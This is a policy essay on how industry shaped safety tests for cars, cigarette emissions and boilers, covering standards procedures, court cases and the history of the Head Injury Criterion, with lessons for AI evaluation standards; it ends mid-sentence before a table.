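# How industry shaped safety tests for cars, emissions and medical devices, and what this suggests for AI evaluation standards

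## Consensus standards and the parts of a safety test

A safety test measures how well a product protects people from some harm, or how much harm the product does. Regulators rely on these tests to decide what firms may sell, and buyers rely on them to compare products. Cars, vehicle exhaust and medical devices have had safety tests for decades, and standards bodies are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI evaluation tests what a system can do or how it behaves. In the older fields, the firms that make the products have helped to write the tests, sometimes by supplying one measure and sometimes by drafting the whole document. Those fields show what has happened when an industry helped to decide how to measure the safety of its own products.

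In 2022 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security ran workshops on how several industries had developed standards, to draw lessons for AI. One recommendation was that standards bodies meet twice a year to review, among other things, how well their standards work. Such a review requires some evidence of success from outside the standard itself.

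### Five parts of a test

In a simple crash test, engineers pull a car into a rigid wall at a fixed speed, with a dummy belted into the driver's seat. Someone must first decide which harm matters, in this case brain injury to the driver. A dummy has no brain to injure, so engineers record a proxy measure in place of the harm. Here, sensors in the dummy's head measure its acceleration during the impact. The test procedure fixes the conditions, instruments and steps, including the speed, the angle of the wall, the dummy's size and position, and how technicians process the sensor signal. A threshold separates a pass from a fail, or one grade from the next. The published result may be the measured number, a star rating, or only the fact that the car is on sale.

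Changing any of these parts can change the result for the same car. If only half of the car's front hits the wall, less of the structure absorbs the impact. A smaller dummy sits closer to the steering wheel. A stricter threshold fails cars that passed the year before, and reporting only "pass" hides the difference between a car just inside the limit and one far inside it.

Different groups may have decided different parts of a safety test. A legislature may have named the harm, university researchers may have proposed the proxy measure, a committee of car engineers may have drafted the procedure, and a regulator may have picked the threshold. Asking whether industry wrote the test is therefore too coarse, because the answer can differ for each part.

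### How a committee makes a standard

Much of the drafting happens outside government. Nongovernmental organisations develop voluntary codes and standards (Coglianese, 2022, *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*). A consensus standard is one that a committee of interested parties has agreed on. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, distinguish industry consortia, whose members are mostly companies, from organisations that also admit academics and civil society groups.

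The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, have the most elaborate procedure, set out in their joint *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). A project begins with a proposal from a national body, a committee or one of a few other eligible parties. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have undertaken to do its work, normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of their votes, and usually at least four or five of those in favour must promise to nominate experts. Proposers also nominate the project leader and should supply a first working draft if they can, which lets a well-prepared party write the starting text.

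The experts then develop the draft in a working group. When they agree on a version, it goes to the national bodies as a committee draft. The national bodies have eight to 16 weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus. National bodies then vote for 12 weeks on an enquiry draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only participating members vote, slightly more than a quarter of them can stop a draft. A draft that needs technical changes after this ballot normally faces another vote. The last ballot, on the final draft, takes six weeks. No technical changes are allowed at this stage, and comments submitted with the votes are held until the next review.

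Companies have no vote in these ballots, but their staff participate earlier as experts in the working group, where most choices about instruments and test conditions take shape.

Two further rules affect safety tests. First, a project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, unless it obtains a single extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results with one another does not count towards this limit, which leaves room for work on repeatability, the degree to which the same test on the same product gives the same result. Second, from May 2027, according to ISO (2026), committees must confirm, revise or withdraw each document by a "stability date". A first edition can run for at most five years, and each confirmation can add up to 12. A committee could therefore leave a test unchanged for 17 years with only one confirmation,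 though it may start a revision at any time.

### What consensus means

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not imply unanimity, according to a note to the definition.

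Whether a standard has consensus depends heavily on how the committee's leadership interprets "sustained" and "important". Under the ISO/IEC rules, the leaders decide case by case which interests count as concerned and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, since sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A standard can therefore be adopted by consensus even if a minority still thinks its test measures the wrong thing.

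In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that develop national standards and sets minimum rules for them. The 2025 edition of these rules (ANSI, 2025) was still in effect, unchanged, in February 2026 (ANSI, 2026). Under the openness requirement, anyone with a direct and material interest may participate. Developers may not impose undue financial barriers, require membership of an organisation to vote, or unreasonably restrict voting by technical qualification.

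ANSI forbids any single interest category, person or organisation to dominate the standards process, but it says only that the process "should" have a balance of interests. Historically, balance has meant that no category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety-related standard, or a majority on any other committee. If a committee falls short of this and has no approved alternative, the standard's developer must seek more participants. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing.

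Producers who hold the maximum one-third of a committee's seats cannot pass a standard by themselves, but they need very little help to block one. ANSI's example of a consensus rule requires a majority of the committee to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. Suppose a committee has 30 members, and ten are producers who all vote no. If the other 20 vote yes, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of those 20 abstains, it fails, with 19 votes out of 29.

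Appeals mostly concern procedure. A standards developer must hear complaints about how it acted, including a complaint that it did not give a technical issue a fair hearing, and the appellant must prove the harm. The developer may also hear appeals on the technical merits, but need not. A recent dispute over a standard for forensic document examination involved this limit. An appellant alleged that one group of stakeholders dominated the committee. The Academy Standards Board, which developed the standard, denied this, said that two appeal panels had ruled in its favour, and replied that a procedural appeal does not settle the standard's technical content (ASB 2026). This is one party's account, but its reading of the appeal's scope fits ANSI's rules. Someone who believes that a committee followed the rules but chose a poor proxy measure may therefore have no way to appeal.

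### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A consensus standard gains legal force most directly when an agency names it in a regulation. Firms must then comply with a text that a private body wrote. That body keeps revising the standard, so the regulation can refer to an old edition until the agency updates it.

Recognition is looser. When a regulator recognises a standard, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, it accepts the standard as one way to show that a product meets some of the requirements, but firms may show this by other means.

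European law has a formal version of this. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* defines a harmonised standard as one developed by a recognised body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) at the Commission's request. The standard gains legal effect when its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), for instance, requires authorities to presume that electrical equipment conforming to such a standard meets the safety objectives the standard covers. Use is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another technical solution must demonstrate compliance without this presumption, which is a reason to follow the standard even where it fits badly.

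The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, cautions in *Presumption of conformity* that publication in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides. The Commission proposed a replacement for that regulation in October 2026. It wants to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and to clarify when it may use "common specifications" as a fallback where standards are not ready. Delays are a current problem, especially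 for the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

The United States has gone further and made private standards the default. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which became law in March 1996, provides that federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this if using those standards would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

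OMB's Circular A-119 gives agencies instructions for applying the act. The latest revision (OMB, 2016) lists five attributes of a consensus body: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Its definition of "impractical" includes cases where a private standard would serve the agency's needs less effectively, so agencies keep real discretion. An agency that writes its own test must still explain why.

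In the circular, OMB advises agencies that standards for methods of measurement or testing, if primarily empirical, will ordinarily warrant "less scrutiny" than standards with less objective content. This is sensible for calibrating a sensor, but much less so for choosing the speed of a crash test or the size of a dummy. Engineers can carry out those choices very precisely, but no experiment can determine whether a small woman's injuries deserve a test of their own.

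### Three arrangements

Tests for cars, emissions and medical devices follow three recurring arrangements, which differ in who controls each part of the test.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the proxy measure and procedure | Who sets the threshold | Why firms comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consensus standard | A committee of interested parties | The same committee, if there is a threshold | Customers' demands, contracts, or acceptance by a regulator |
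| Government rule built from industry-supplied parts | A regulator, which adopts or adapts work by industry engineers | The regulator | Legal obligation |
| Independent rating | A body that the measured firms do not control | The same body | Publicity and buyers' choices |

Government rules, private standards and independent ratings overlap. When a regulator recognizes a private standard, that standard comes close to being a government rule. A rating body may use the same dummy and head measurement as the regulator, and its independence then lies in the crash conditions, the threshold and the published score. Such a body is also independent only of the firms whose products it tests. Insurers pay for some crash ratings, and they have an interest in cheaper claims.

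### Why firms take part, and why regulators want them to

A standard gives a manufacturer one target instead of several. The European Commission argues that harmonised standards help businesses show compliance, reduce costs and sell across the EU. A manufacturer with a seat on the standards committee also learns about the test early and can oppose procedures in which its products would do badly. It can earn licence income too, because ANSI and ISO/IEC both allow standards to require patented technology if the patent holder offers licences on acceptable terms. Small firms evidently value these seats. In December 2026, SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies in the new European rules.

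Regulators want to draw on firms' knowledge at low cost. The goals of OMB's policy include saving the government the cost of developing its own standards, reducing the burden of compliance and using private expertise. Trade law also encourages the use of consensus standards, since US agencies may not use standards to create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce.

Mueller and Yoo generalize from these advantages to recommend private consensus standards for governing AI. They argue that such standards draw on the people closest to the technology, adapt faster than legislation and cross borders easily. The European average of six years somewhat weakens the claim about speed. Their stronger argument compares consensus standards with the alternatives. They concede that industry can capture standards, and that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that diverge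 from the public's. But the people best placed to speak for public values tend to lack the technical knowledge to write workable measures, and a regulator working alone has to get that knowledge from somewhere. This argument is strongest for the test procedure, because people without technical knowledge can end up writing tests that laboratories cannot run. It is weaker for the choice of harm and the threshold, which determine how much risk other people must accept.

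## What counts as industry influence on a measure

Industry influence is any change to a test's measure, procedure, threshold or date that would not have happened without the involvement of the firms whose products are tested. A firm can help write a test without influencing it in this sense. If a carmaker's engineer suggests how often the sensor in a crash dummy's head should take a reading, and any competent engineer would have suggested the same, the firm has only saved the committee some work.

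Applying this definition means comparing the measure with what would have existed without the firms, and the result depends on who takes their place. If nobody replaces the industry's engineers, the test might have been cruder or might not have existed, so even their most useful technical advice counts as influence. A better comparison replaces the firms' staff with people who know just as much but have no stake in which products pass. The firms had influence, for better or worse, if those people would have chosen differently; otherwise they supplied expertise. Often only the industry has the knowledge and no such people exist, so a finding of influence is usually an estimate.

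Industry can influence a measure even when everyone on the committee behaves well. In *Standards and anti competitive behavior the Hydrolevel case* (2011), the American Society of Civil Engineers argues that interested parties who take part act ethically, and do society a service, if the committee is balanced and its members disclose their interests and work in good faith. Those conditions make a slanted test less likely, but they don't rule it out, because an engineer may sincerely believe in the procedure under which her employer's products do best.

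An agency may rely on a measure that industry shaped without being captured. Capture is the broader charge that an agency generally serves the firms it is supposed to control. In *Setting Safety Standards*, a comparison of public and private safety rules, Cheit (1990) notes that the classic theories of capture came from studies of agencies that set prices or controlled entry to a market. He thinks they fit safety regulation much less well, since governments often adopt safety rules over business objections.

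A firm that falsifies its test result commits fraud by deceiving others, but it doesn't change the test itself. A firm that designs its product to do well under the tested conditions doesn't change the test either, and it isn't being dishonest.

### Five channels, and evidence for each

Committee seats are the most visible channel for industry influence. Membership lists show who had the opportunity to change a test, but even a large majority of seats does not prove that anyone used that opportunity. Successive drafts, ballots and minutes are better evidence because they can show that a threshold changed after a particular firm objected to it.

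Industry control of data and test equipment is harder to see from outside. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private body, recommends limits for about 600 substances in workplace air. Cheit cites a study which found that the organisation had relied heavily or entirely on unpublished communications from companies for 104 substances. Outsiders could not check those limits against the data. To show that the companies had changed a limit, an investigator would have to obtain the data or repeat the experiments, and arrive at a different number.

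Research funders can affect a test long before a committee meets, by influencing which questions scientists study and which instruments they use. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives the example of the Brussels Declaration, a set of guidelines for using science in policymaking. Researchers found that the tobacco and alcohol industries had influenced the declaration, which did not report its funding. Grant records can reveal this kind of influence, as can a comparison between funded and independent laboratories that studied the same question.

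Comments and lawsuits leave the fullest public record. A reader can compare an agency's proposal with its final rule and see which firms asked for the changes, although the agency may have had other reasons for making them. Lawsuits can also get a rule struck down. Carmakers sued in 1972 over the dummies in a US crash test rule. Cheit reports that most rules from two US agencies, one for workplace safety and one for consumer product safety, were challenged in court, and that few of those survived.

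Delay affects only the date of a standard, and firms can profit from it because they keep selling their existing products. Committees are slow even when everyone wants the standard, so lateness alone is weak evidence of industry influence. A workable method that lay unused for years would be stronger evidence, especially alongside letters from firms asking for more time.

### The machine test for cigarette tar

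Lawsuits against American tobacco companies made many of their internal documents public, so the history of the cigarette test is unusually easy to examine. In this test, a machine draws on a cigarette with a motor-driven syringe. According to *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior*, the machine takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds once a minute. A filter pad collects the smoke particles, which the laboratory analyses to calculate the tar and nicotine yields.

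Manufacturers put tiny holes in cigarette filters. On the test machine the holes stay open, and air flows through them and dilutes the smoke. If half of each 35-millilitre puff enters through the holes, only 17.5 millilitres pass through the burning tobacco, and the machine records less tar. A smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes, so the smoker gets less air and more smoke than the machine does.

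Smokers also compensate for weaker cigarettes. They want a certain dose of nicotine, so they tend "to take bigger, deeper, or more frequent puffs", according to a US government notice quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *Guidance Allowing 'FTC Method' Claims for Cigarettes Rescinded* (2008). This undermines the machine's ranking of brands as well as its measured yields, because people puff hardest on the brands that test weakest. If they puffed equally hard on every brand, the machine would understate all yields by a similar factor and might still rank the brands correctly.

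The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government agency that polices advertising in the United States, was the first to make this method official. In 1966 it ended a ban on advertising tar and nicotine figures, allowing companies to publish them if they made no health claims alongside them. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*, the FTC then set up its own laboratory, asked the public how to modify an existing procedure called the Cambridge Filter Method, and adopted a modified version. The FTC later explained that most public health officials at the time believed less tar could mean less lung cancer.

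The industry played a larger part in the international standard. CORESTA, a tobacco industry research association, published a similar method in 1969, and ISO adopted a common one in 1991. Bialous and Yach (2001), in *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, searched the companies' documents for the history of the ISO tobacco standards. They concluded that the industry, through CORESTA, played a major role in determining the scientific evidence and in suggesting the standards that ISO eventually adopted. In one document, a 1993 Philip Morris research letter, the writer described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and put the industry's share of the ISO committee at about 80%.

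Richard Baker, a scientist at British American Tobacco, replied to Bialous and Yach in 2002 in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*. He accused them of selective quotation and pointed out that the FTC, not the industry, had specified the first standard. He wrote that the ISO method harmonised national methods whose small differences had changed tar yields by about 10%, and that CORESTA had first organised many comparisons between laboratories. He said the method was meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, and that nobody had ever expected it to predict what a smoker inhales. He also argued that smokers compensate only partially in the short term, so those who switch to a low-tar brand do take in somewhat less.

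Baker put the tobacco companies' share of the ISO committee at 44%. Shatenstein countered in *Smoke in the machine* that nearly all the other members came from the industry's partners and suppliers. If so, the two figures may differ mainly in whom they count as industry.

Baker is persuasive about the choice of proxy and the fixed puffs. The FTC had settled both before CORESTA published a method, so the ISO committee's membership cannot explain either. His point about purpose is weaker, because governments later set legal limits on these yields, and a limit protects smokers only if the yield is related to what they inhale.

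The industry's influence is easier to defend as an explanation of how long the method lasted. OxyRomandie's *Internal tobacco industry documents related to ventilated filters* includes a 1983 paper from Philip Morris's records by Davis, Lombardo and Prue, who had watched smokers cover the filter's ventilation holes during the last few puffs, although the same smokers denied it. An earlier interview study had found that between 32% and 69% of smokers blocked the holes. Yet ISO's standard for a more intense test, with the holes fully blocked, dates from 2018. According to *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*, the machine in that test takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds, which is 110 millilitres a minute compared with 35 in the older method, before allowing for the blocked holes.

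Those 35 years should not all be attributed to the committee's membership. The FTC sold no cigarettes, yet it withdrew its own guidance only in November 2008, 25 years after the paper on blocked holes. A disinterested committee would probably have moved sooner than ISO did, but the FTC's record suggests that such a committee might still have taken decades.

The holes are a case of designing to the test. They would have lowered the measured yield even if no tobacco company had ever taken part in ISO's work.

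The older method remains the legal test in the European Union, where a cigarette may yield at most 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. In 2018 a Dutch foundation, Youth Smoking Prevention, asked the authorities to remove non-compliant filter cigarettes from the market. The Dutch public health institute had already tested brands with the holes covered. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the institute found up to 26 times as much tar as "the official norm". That norm must be a brand's own official yield, since 26 times the legal limit would be more than a quarter of a gram of tar per cigarette. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), from the foundation's campaign site, puts average yields in actual use at two to three times the official figures.

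The case went to the EU's highest court twice. According to *Filter cigarettes* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022), a summary of the first ruling, the ISO method is valid and binds manufacturers, but not the general public, because the EU never published it in its Official Journal. The judges also found that the tobacco industry's participation at ISO does not in itself invalidate the standards, as the consultancy Obelis notes. A Rotterdam court then allowed the foundation to rely on another method. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that people must have free access to standards that determine their legal rights, but that the foundation could not invoke a different test because it had had access to the standards.

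A campaigner with better measurements therefore cannot use them to show that a cigarette breaks the limit. The European Commission can change the method, and could do so in an expected revision of the tobacco directive. But a Commission spokesperson would not confirm that proposals would appear in December, according to Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*.

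### Two cases in the US Supreme Court

The cigarette documents leave the counterfactual uncertain. In two American lawsuits over standards, courts established in much more detail who had done what.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels. One paragraph of the code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a gauge glass, because a boiler short of water can overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. A newer competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

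*American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (US Supreme Court, 1982) describes what McDonnell & Miller did next. One of the company's vice presidents, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied, and worded it to draw a negative answer. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and forwarded the letter to Hardin. He wrote the reply and classed it as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it.

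Hardin wrote that a delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That did not follow from the code, since an installer could place the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet the code.

After Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it confirmed the intent of its first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. After a newspaper covered the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It had not discovered James's part in the original inquiry, which came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

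The Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers did with apparent authority, even if they acted only for their employers' benefit. The majority reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse, and that making it liable only for acts it had approved would have given it a reason to learn as little as possible about its volunteers. Cheit puts the judgment against ASME, which had refused to settle, at $9.5 million.

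Only the interpretation of the code changed in this affair, not its wording, but that interpretation served as the threshold for a gas company deciding what to buy. The definition of influence therefore has to include official interpretations of a test as well as its text. Unusually, the counterfactual is also clear, because without McDonnell & Miller's involvement there would have been no inquiry and no damaging reply.

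The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association writes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments routinely adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. A maker of plastic conduit proposed allowing plastic as well, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. The country's largest producer of steel conduit, together with other steel interests, packed the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against the proposal, and it failed.

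A jury found the steel producer liable under antitrust law, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. He relied on a doctrine that protects firms when they petition the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. It held that a private association of market participants is not a legislature, even if legislatures often copy its code. The steel interests had obeyed the association's rules, but the Court held that this did not protect them, because standards benefit competition only if there are safeguards against bias by members with an economic interest. The holding covers harm that a standard causes in the market directly, rather than through adoption into law, at least where an interested party helps decide the standard. Two weeks later the Court sent another case, *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing,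 Inc* (1988), back for reconsideration in light of this ruling.

After these rulings, standards bodies had a financial reason to supervise their volunteers, and firms could no longer assume that following a committee's rules would protect them. But in both cases an excluded competitor had brought the suit and paid for it. If every producer in an industry prefers the same weak test, there may be no excluded competitor to sue. The people the test fails to protect are unlikely to learn who drafted it, let alone have the money for a long lawsuit.

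In both cases, the dominant firms also wanted a product kept out in the name of safety, and their influence made the standard look stricter. A standard can therefore be demanding even when the firms it measures have influenced it.

### The boiler code and Cheit's comparison

The code at the centre of the Hydrolevel case is usually described as a success for private standards. According to Cheit, ASME's reputation rests almost entirely on the code, whose 24 volumes cover everything from heating boilers to nuclear reactors. By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted it. Adoption on that scale shows that governments trusted the code, but measuring how many explosions it prevented would require accident rates from places with and without it, or from before and after its adoption.

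The cutoff rule suggests an advantage in measuring something close to the physical cause of harm. A boiler's water level is very close to the cause of the explosion, so a manufacturer has little room to improve the reading without also making the boiler safer. Tar measured by a smoking machine has no such direct link to what a smoker inhales.

Cheit's study is useful because single cases like these can support almost any view of private standards. He looked for hazards for which both a government agency and a private body had written rules, and found four suitable pairs. He interviewed 72 people in 1984 and 1985.

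| Hazard | Government agency | Private body |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | NFPA |
| Woodstoves | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Underwriters Laboratories |
| Gas space heaters | Consumer Product Safety Commission | An ANSI committee under the American Gas Association Laboratories |
| Fire safety in aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration | NFPA |

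Grain elevators store and move grain in bulk, and the dust can explode. Between 1976 and 1987, 273 explosions in the US grain-handling industry killed 146 people. A first explosion, often small, shakes settled dust into the air, where it fuels much larger ones. A layer of dust a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to fuel them. To prevent explosions, operators can remove ignition sources, such as welding and overheated bearings, or remove the dust.

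Industry preferred to concentrate on ignition, and the NFPA standard relied entirely on ignition control and did not cover dust. This was a serious gap because, in two surveys of past explosions, investigators could not identify the ignition source in more than half the cases, and sources that cannot be found cannot be reliably eliminated. OSHA's rule did cover dust, but the agency took almost ten years to produce it, and both the grain industry's association and the White House budget office considered it unreasonable. Cheit judged that the rule was probably worth its cost but admitted that the data were weak.

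The same private standard was strict on technical matters. Cheit thought some of its engineering provisions were so demanding that they would look unreasonable by the criteria people apply to government rules. NFPA had also developed the standard more than 50 years before OSHA considered writing one. Cheit's explanation for the contrast is that managers thinking about cost and politics dominated the decision to keep dust control out, while engineers following professional norms wrote the technical parts.

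Across the four pairs, Cheit found partial support for the common belief that public standards are stricter than private ones and more prone to excess. Private bodies tended to act earlier and to keep revising their standards, whereas agencies often acted after a disaster, wrote one rule and left it alone. Some agencies also chose their targets badly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission spent substantial resources on rules for matchbook covers and swimming pool slides, which courts overturned.

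Staff at private bodies can also want more safety than the members do. Cheit cites an earlier study that found that staff at the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers obtained stricter results than the member companies would have supported. Fear of lawsuits or government regulation can also make private standards stricter.

Cheit chose private organisations with the best reputations and left out trade associations, which he considered the least likely to serve the public. His findings therefore indicate what private bodies can achieve, but are weak evidence of how the typical one performs. Hazards covered by both public and private rules are also rare, and each side may have written its rules with the other in mind.

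Cheit also found that private standards bodies were reluctant to address consumers' misuse of products, which he attributes mostly to liability law. This reluctance could make tests less representative of real use. For example, a smoker who covers the filter holes is not using the cigarette as the machine does, and a committee could leave that behaviour out of its test without anyone falsifying a number. Cheit advised governments to look for such gaps in private standards and write rules to fill them, as OSHA had done with grain dust.

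## How head injury was turned into a number

Since the early 1970s, crash tests have usually used the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) as a proxy for brain injury. Engineers calculate this single number from the acceleration of a dummy's head. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses it in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, its rule on frontal-crash protection. A university laboratory and engineers at two carmakers supplied most of the components of HIC, and NHTSA combined them and set the limits.

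### A curve drawn by hand

Much of the early research took place at Wayne State University in Detroit. UBC Wiki's *Injury Criteria* traces it to 1943, when E. S. Gurdjian and J. E. Webster studied head injury in dogs. In the 1950s, researchers there blew air onto the exposed membrane around animals' brains. They found that animals could withstand high pressure if it was very brief, but that lower pressure injured them if it lasted longer, according to *Towards clinical management of traumatic brain injury*. A useful measure of a blow would therefore have to combine its strength and duration.

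Animal tests could not show how much impact a human head can withstand. In 1954 Ford commissioned Wayne State University to find out by dropping human heads and whole embalmed bodies onto steel (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005, *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards*). The whole-body tests consisted of 23 drops of four cadavers, aged 63 to 76, at 11 to 15 miles an hour.

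Concussion cannot be detected in a dead brain, so the researchers recorded skull fractures instead. They relied on a clinical observation that about 80% of patients with concussion also had a simple crack in the skull. Gurdjian and his co-workers concluded that the load that breaks the skull also indicates what the brain can tolerate. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems - II* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999) describes their reasoning and sets out NHTSA's own for a later revision. But the 80% figure does not show that the two injuries begin at the same load, and about a fifth of the patients had a concussion without such a fracture, so a car could prevent skull fractures and still leave people with brain injuries.

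H. R. Lissner and colleagues published the result in 1960 as the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, which they had drawn by hand through their data points. It plots acceleration against duration, and blows above the line count as dangerous. By 1963 the researchers had combined their skull-fracture data with results from concussed animals and human volunteers in a single curve. Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues (1998) note in NHTSA's first report on the revision that the volunteers went through longer, gentler decelerations and had no apparent injuries.

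King (2000), who was himself at Wayne State, wrote in *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics* that the curve was based on "very few data points" and questionable instruments, though later experiments on primates supported the curve. Researchers now have far more data. The database in *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation* covers 329 head impacts on 234 cadavers.

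### From the curve to a formula

The curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Its slope implies that a blow becomes dangerous when its duration, multiplied by its acceleration to the power of 2.5, reaches a fixed value. In 1966 Charles Gadd of General Motors (GM) turned this relationship into an index. He raised the acceleration at each moment to the power of 2.5, added up the results over the impact, and set the danger level at 1,000, which matched some of the Wayne State data. With acceleration in g (multiples of gravity) and time in seconds, a steady 100 g reaches that level in 10 milliseconds (ms). Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it.

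John Versace, of Ford's safety research office, pointed out in 1971 that the Wayne State curve used average accelerations, so testers should also compare it with an average. NHTSA then modified his formula. A simple case shows the difference between the three versions. Suppose a head slows at 100 g for 5 ms and then at 20 g for another 15 ms. Gadd's index gives 527. Versace's formula averages the whole 20 ms, which comes to 40 g, and gives only 202, because the gentle part dilutes the sharp part. NHTSA's version looks for the stretch of the impact with the highest score, here the first 5 ms, and gives 500:

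HIC = maximum over t1 and t2 of (t2 − t1) × [average acceleration between t1 and t2]^2.5

Here t1 and t2 are the start and end of the stretch, in seconds, and the acceleration is in g.

NHTSA proposed in 1972 to replace Gadd's index in Standard 208 with this formula, and had adopted it by 1973. James Newman, a biomechanical engineer, complained at the 2005 workshop that the agency had introduced it without peer review. The carmakers were contesting other parts of the standard at the time. In March 1972 their trade association asked NHTSA for the evidence that existing seat belts could meet the injury criteria, according to the agency's reply (Toms (1972), in *FMVSS Interpretation*).

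Gadd and Versace worked for firms whose cars would have to pass the test, but they seem to have contributed more expertise than influence. Researchers at the university chose skull fracture as a proxy, and both men's formulas closely follow the university's curve. Engineers with no stake in the outcome might well have produced similar formulas. Ford's money may have mattered more because it helped determine which experiments came first, although nothing in this history suggests that Ford wanted a lenient result.

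### Moving the limit

A limit on HIC sets a maximum score and a maximum length for the time interval used to calculate it. At first the interval had no maximum length. In 1986 NHTSA considered a proposal to set one at 17 ms, because volunteers had undergone long decelerations with little sign of injury. When the agency rescored existing crash tests with this limit, the failure rate fell from 46% to 35%. NHTSA did not want to relax the rule that much, so it chose 36 ms and kept the maximum score at 1,000.

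In the late 1990s the American Automobile Manufacturers Association (AAMA) proposed a maximum of 700 over 15 ms, which Canada already used. It argued that no skull in the original experiments had broken in an impact longer than 13 ms. NHTSA had planned to keep the old limit, but it adopted AAMA's proposal in 2000.

The new rule is more lenient than the old one for long blows and stricter for short ones. A steady deceleration of 60 g gives about 27,885 when raised to the power of 2.5. Over 36 ms, the HIC is 0.036 × 27,885, or about 1,004, just over the old limit of 1,000. The new rule counts only 15 ms of the same deceleration, so the score is about 418, well below the new limit of 700. A steady deceleration of up to about 74 g now passes however long it lasts. A 10 ms blow could reach 100 g under the old limit, but can reach only about 87 g under the new one.

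These differences nearly cancelled out in real crash tests. Of 295 tests NHTSA examined, 25 failed the old limit and 28 failed the new one, so the carmakers' proposal did not weaken the rule for the average man. Industry researchers had also opposed an earlier attempt to loosen the limit. In 1982 an ISO working group recommended raising the maximum from 1,000 to 1,500 for dummies wearing seat belts. Priya Prasad of Ford and Harold Mertz of GM, who set out the US delegation's position in 1985, found that the evidence did not support 1,500.

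The limits for children are more doubtful because researchers had almost no data on how children's heads break. In 1998 NHTSA tried three ways of scaling the adult limit of 1,000 down to a one-year-old. Scaling by head size alone gave 1,344, which would mean infants are tougher than adults. Using the strength of tendons as a stand-in for the joints between the skull bones gave 659, and using the stiffness of the bones gave 138.

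For the new 15 ms limit, NHTSA built computer models of heads of different ages, while AAMA scaled the adult limit with its own method. That method assumed that brain tissue strengthens with age at the same rate as the tendon in the heel. Eppinger and colleagues give both sets of results:

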